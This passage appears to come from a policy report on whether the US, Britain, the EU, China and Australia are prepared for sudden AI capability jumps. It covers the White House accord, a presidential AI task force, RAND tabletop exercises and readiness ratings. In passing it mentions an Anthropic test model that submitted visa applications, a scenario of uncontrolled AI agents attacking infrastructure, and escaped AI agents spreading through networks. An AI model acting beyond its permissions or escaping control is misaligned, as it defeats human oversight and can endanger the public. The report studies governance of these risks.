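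The House Science Committee approved a bill on 25 June to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add rules on containing models. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December.

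## How ready are governments now?

A government that is ready for a jump in AI capability should be able to produce a plan, name the person who would make the decisions and show that officials have rehearsed the plan. In early December 2026, none of the United States, Britain, the European Union, China and Australia had made all three public. Some of the missing plans may be classified, but hospitals, developers and allies would have to carry out much of any response, and they would need to see the plan to follow it.

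### The White House accord

With no new federal law in place, the United States relies heavily on a promise by six companies. On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. He then drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

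The accord has four points. They centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what models can do, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that company boards would also oversee the work, and that the White House was considering whether to turn the promises into binding rules.

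For now nobody can directly enforce the accord's commitments. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Amazon has since released Ergo, an open-weight model that could not be recalled if a later audit found problems.

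Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the accord to Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found. If the accord did prompt that decision, it would be a real achievement, but the companies might have told the government anyway. Anthropic warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, months before the accord.

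### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The last column of the table is a judgment about what each leader's main job could contribute in an emergency.

| Leader | Main job | What the job could contribute |
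|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Intelligence on foreign developers, and links to allies |
| Emil Michael (vice chair) | Defence undersecretary and Pentagon technology chief | Military technical staff and contracts with developers |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Legal action against companies that mislead the public |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Extra staff, including from the US Tech Force |

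*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That set a 120-day deadline, which falls around 12 February 2027. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI models can handle would slightly more than double in those 120 days.

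At the same meeting, the members commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) lists the study's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The list has no separate entry for AI that speeds up AI research, which could produce the next jump in capability.

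Two projects matter most for contingency planning. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It is unclear whether "other problems" would include a dangerous capability that a company finds in its own tests, when nothing has gone wrong.

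The leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late notification. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But Stan, citing a White House account reported by Bloomberg, adds that the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

Trump's task force has influence but little authority of its own. He announced it without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It cannot order a developer to pause a model or hand over test results, so its members would have to use the powers of their own agencies. None of its four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models and sent the export order against Fable 5. CISA, which would have to warn hospitals and power companies, is not a member.

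Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can give the accord some force because it can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that advertised independent audits and then skipped them might face a case. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but such cases take months or years, so they are no help in an emergency.

The task force is still an improvement on June, when Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury through a chance remark. A developer with bad news now has an obvious official to call, and that official can reach the president quickly. Having Kupor on the task force would also help in a staffing crisis. Executive Order 14409 had already directed his office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force.

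### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The January 2025 edition covers acute risks, which are sudden events that may need an emergency response, and gives planners a worst case to prepare for in each. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse, and covered it in a separate analysis in July 2025.

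Treating AI as a gradual risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or public trust, but not for a capability jump, which can develop over years inside a company and then require a decision within days. Without a worst-case scenario for such a jump, planners cannot easily work out how many testers or hospital engineers they would need.

The technology department, DSIT, would probably lead at first, since it is responsible for AI policy and for UK AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre would handle the technical side of an attack, and a serious emergency would go to COBR. Britain recently rehearsed its response to a pandemic, but there appears to be no published account of ministers rehearsing their response to a leap in AI. UK AISI has helped design such a rehearsal for other governments.

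In the European Union, more bodies could lead the response. The AI Office deals with developers, EU-CyCLONe coordinates national cyber authorities, and ministers meet in the Council. If an AI model gained a dangerous new hacking skill, all three could be involved before anyone is attacked. In its March 2025 preparedness strategy, the European Commission promised an EU-wide risk assessment and regular exercises, but the most relevant rehearsals on record took place in individual member states.

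### China's emergency system

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its national emergency planning. Its February 2025 plan mentions AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. The State Council, headed by the premier, leads the response to the most serious emergencies, and local governments handle smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on developers' safety policies appeared earlier, describe a system with four phases:

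1. Prevention: officials and companies reduce the chance of an emergency.
2. Warning: they watch for danger and raise the alarm.
3. Response: they contain the emergency and limit the harm.
4. Recovery: they restore services and learn from what happened.

Chinese authorities are extending this system to advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues found that the first two phases still lacked concrete mechanisms for it, and suggested adding pre-agreed safety measures and tests for dangerous capabilities. These phases matter most in a capability jump, since there may be no harm to respond to or recover from. AI's inclusion in the national plan is therefore evidence that leaders take the subject seriously, but not that anyone would notice a jump.

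Some reporting deadlines are short. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had an hour to report a serious cyber incident, compared with the 15 days California normally gives AI developers. In both places, however, the deadline runs from an incident, not from a discovery in a laboratory.

Chinese rules also call for drills of specialised emergency plans at least every three years. No AI drill has been made public. A three-year cycle would be far too slow when open-weight models can match a new hacking skill within months of its appearance.

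### Australia

Australia plans to use its general crisis framework for AI incidents. This could put the cybersecurity minister in charge of emergencies that have little to do with hacking, as Grundy and Sadler warned. Australia could test this arrangement cheaply through its national exercise programme, but there is no public record that it has done so.

### What the RAND exercises found

The best public evidence on how officials might behave comes from tabletop exercises run by the research institute RAND. Its "Day After AGI" series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. RAND has run at least 26 sessions using four scenarios, and six of those sessions used a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

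*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game format in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and usually play the president's senior national security team. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, they discuss what to recommend, and then the crisis gets worse. Note-takers record which questions the decisions depended on and which plans or tools the players wished they had.

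*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate RAND project that used a similar method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The table gives the scenarios with the most relevant findings.

| Scenario | Sessions | Invented crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it |
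| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; then a US company says it has got there and asks for help |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then an equally able open-weight model appears |

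The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to a pure capability jump, because nobody has been hurt when the company makes its claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Their advice then depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

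Players of Robot Insurgency did not know who had attacked, and the best responses to the possible culprits were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise forces to protect Taiwan if China was responsible, but to work with China to lock down networks if an AI agent had escaped. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

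Players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the government's broad list of critical sectors instead. They doubted that officials could shut down particular robots or vehicles without shutting down all of them. They also said that the United States had neither worked out a response plan nor built the means to carry one out.

The real breach of Hugging Face shows that the concern about attribution was reasonable, since the public learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. An AI agent that nobody recognised or admitted to owning might have gone unidentified for much longer.

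*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 participants in a biological scenario debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people most likely to misuse them. The participants most wanted better surveillance for new diseases. Governments would need that for natural pandemics too, so the investment is easy to defend.

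In each of the three European sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary run of cyberattacks. They could not test the model themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also lacked a baseline assessment of which public systems were most exposed, so they could not decide whom to help first.

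Politics made this harder because the fictional government had funded and promoted FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Once the open-weight rival appeared, pressure on the developer no longer achieved much. Shamir and colleagues also report that officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

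These findings are useful, but they do not measure readiness. In Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same session. RAND also deliberately chose an extreme case of loss of control, in which almost any government would look unprepared. The American and European results both point to a need for thresholds, plans and independent testers, but the same organisation designed both sets of exercises, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

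The sessions also did not test the practical steps of a response. The players talked about working with AI companies, but nobody had to find the right telephone number, draft an order or get a hospital to install a fix. Exercise Cygnus tested more of these steps in Britain in 2016, but by the time Covid-19 arrived, the government still had not fixed most of the problems the exercise had revealed.

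### Other rehearsals

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Canadian think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise on how AI might develop and what that could mean for security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most difficult scenarios. This kind of exercise helps officials decide what to plan for, but does not test a plan.

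In the United States, CISA ran an exercise with companies in 2024, but the scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system rather than a new AI capability. AI companies have also been running their own exercises, Axios reported in October 2026. A company can learn from these how fast it could stop one of its models, but the government learns little unless it takes part, because the slowest step may be coordination between the two. Anthropic took less than five hours to switch the model off after the Fable 5 order, but the company and the government had already spent much of the day arguing about whether it should.

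### The channel between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither government has publicly described using the channel, and it is unclear who would answer a call or what would count as an incident.

The cryptographic weaknesses were an early opportunity to use the US-China channel, since they affect algorithms used worldwide. According to public accounts, the US government told Britain, but the accounts do not mention China. The US had good reason to be cautious, because a warning could have helped Chinese intelligence find the weaknesses and read American messages. The channel is therefore a poor way to share news of a dangerous skill. It could be much more useful if an AI agent escaped and spread through both countries' networks, because both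 governments would want to stop it and each would need to know that the other had not sent it.

Earlier hotlines suggest that having a line does not ensure that calls will be answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Washington and Moscow have long sent test messages over their hotline every hour. Regular test calls about invented AI incidents would show whether anyone was on duty, without either side having to disclose secrets.

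### Are governments readier than they look?

Governments can probably do more than the public record shows. The NSA's tests are classified, and a British or Chinese crisis plan could easily be secret too. Governments also faced real events in 2026, and may learn more from them than from a two-hour exercise. Commerce acted against Fable 5 about a day after the Treasury heard of the jailbreak. In December, American and British agencies issued coordinated advice on cryptography before the companies had identified themselves.

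But those cases were fairly easy. The developers were American, they were talking to the government, and they either kept the dangerous model to themselves or could switch it off. All the cases mainly concerned computer security, where agencies have decades of practice. No government has yet dealt with a jump that arrived in an open-weight model, concerned biology, or came from a developer that refused to talk. Success in December is good evidence of how governments would handle the next warning from Anthropic or OpenAI, but weak evidence of how they would handle those harder cases.

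### A rating for each government

The table rates five governments on the first five steps of a response. "Shown" means the government took the step in a real AI case in 2026. "On paper" means it has a relevant power, plan or team, but there is no public record of the government using it for a capability jump. "Weak" means the evidence points to a clear gap. The ratings are judgments, and a classified plan could change several of them.

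| Government | Learn | Assess | Decide | Act | Inform the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Shown: developers reported Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses, though no federal law required it | Shown, in part: CAISI tested Fable 5 but is small; the quality of the NSA's tests is classified | Shown, in part: restricted Fable 5 in about a day, without published criteria | Shown, in part: an export letter worked; no clear power to stop a model at home | Shown, in part: clear advice in December, but no published letter in June |
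| Britain | Shown: heard of the cryptographic weaknesses through its US partner by 3 December | Shown: tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before launch | On paper: COBR can meet fast; any AI trigger is unknown | On paper: broad emergency powers, never used | Shown: confirmed the cryptographic discovery on 3 December |
| European Union | On paper: developers must report large training runs and serious incidents | Weak: legal access to models, but few testers | On paper: several bodies could lead; no published threshold for a crisis | On paper: the Commission can seek a recall | On paper: national cyber networks can share warnings |
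| China | Unknown: companies register public services, but what they report about dangerous skills is not public | Unknown: no public record of government tests for a jump | On paper: AI is in the national plan, and the State Council leads in the gravest cases | On paper: strong control over domestic services, but not over published weights | Unknown: no public AI alert to judge by |
| Australia | Weak: depends on allies and foreign companies | Unknown: its access to unreleased models is not public | On paper: a general crisis framework, with cyber as the closest category | Weak: most leading developers are abroad | Shown: urged a faster move to new encryption in December |
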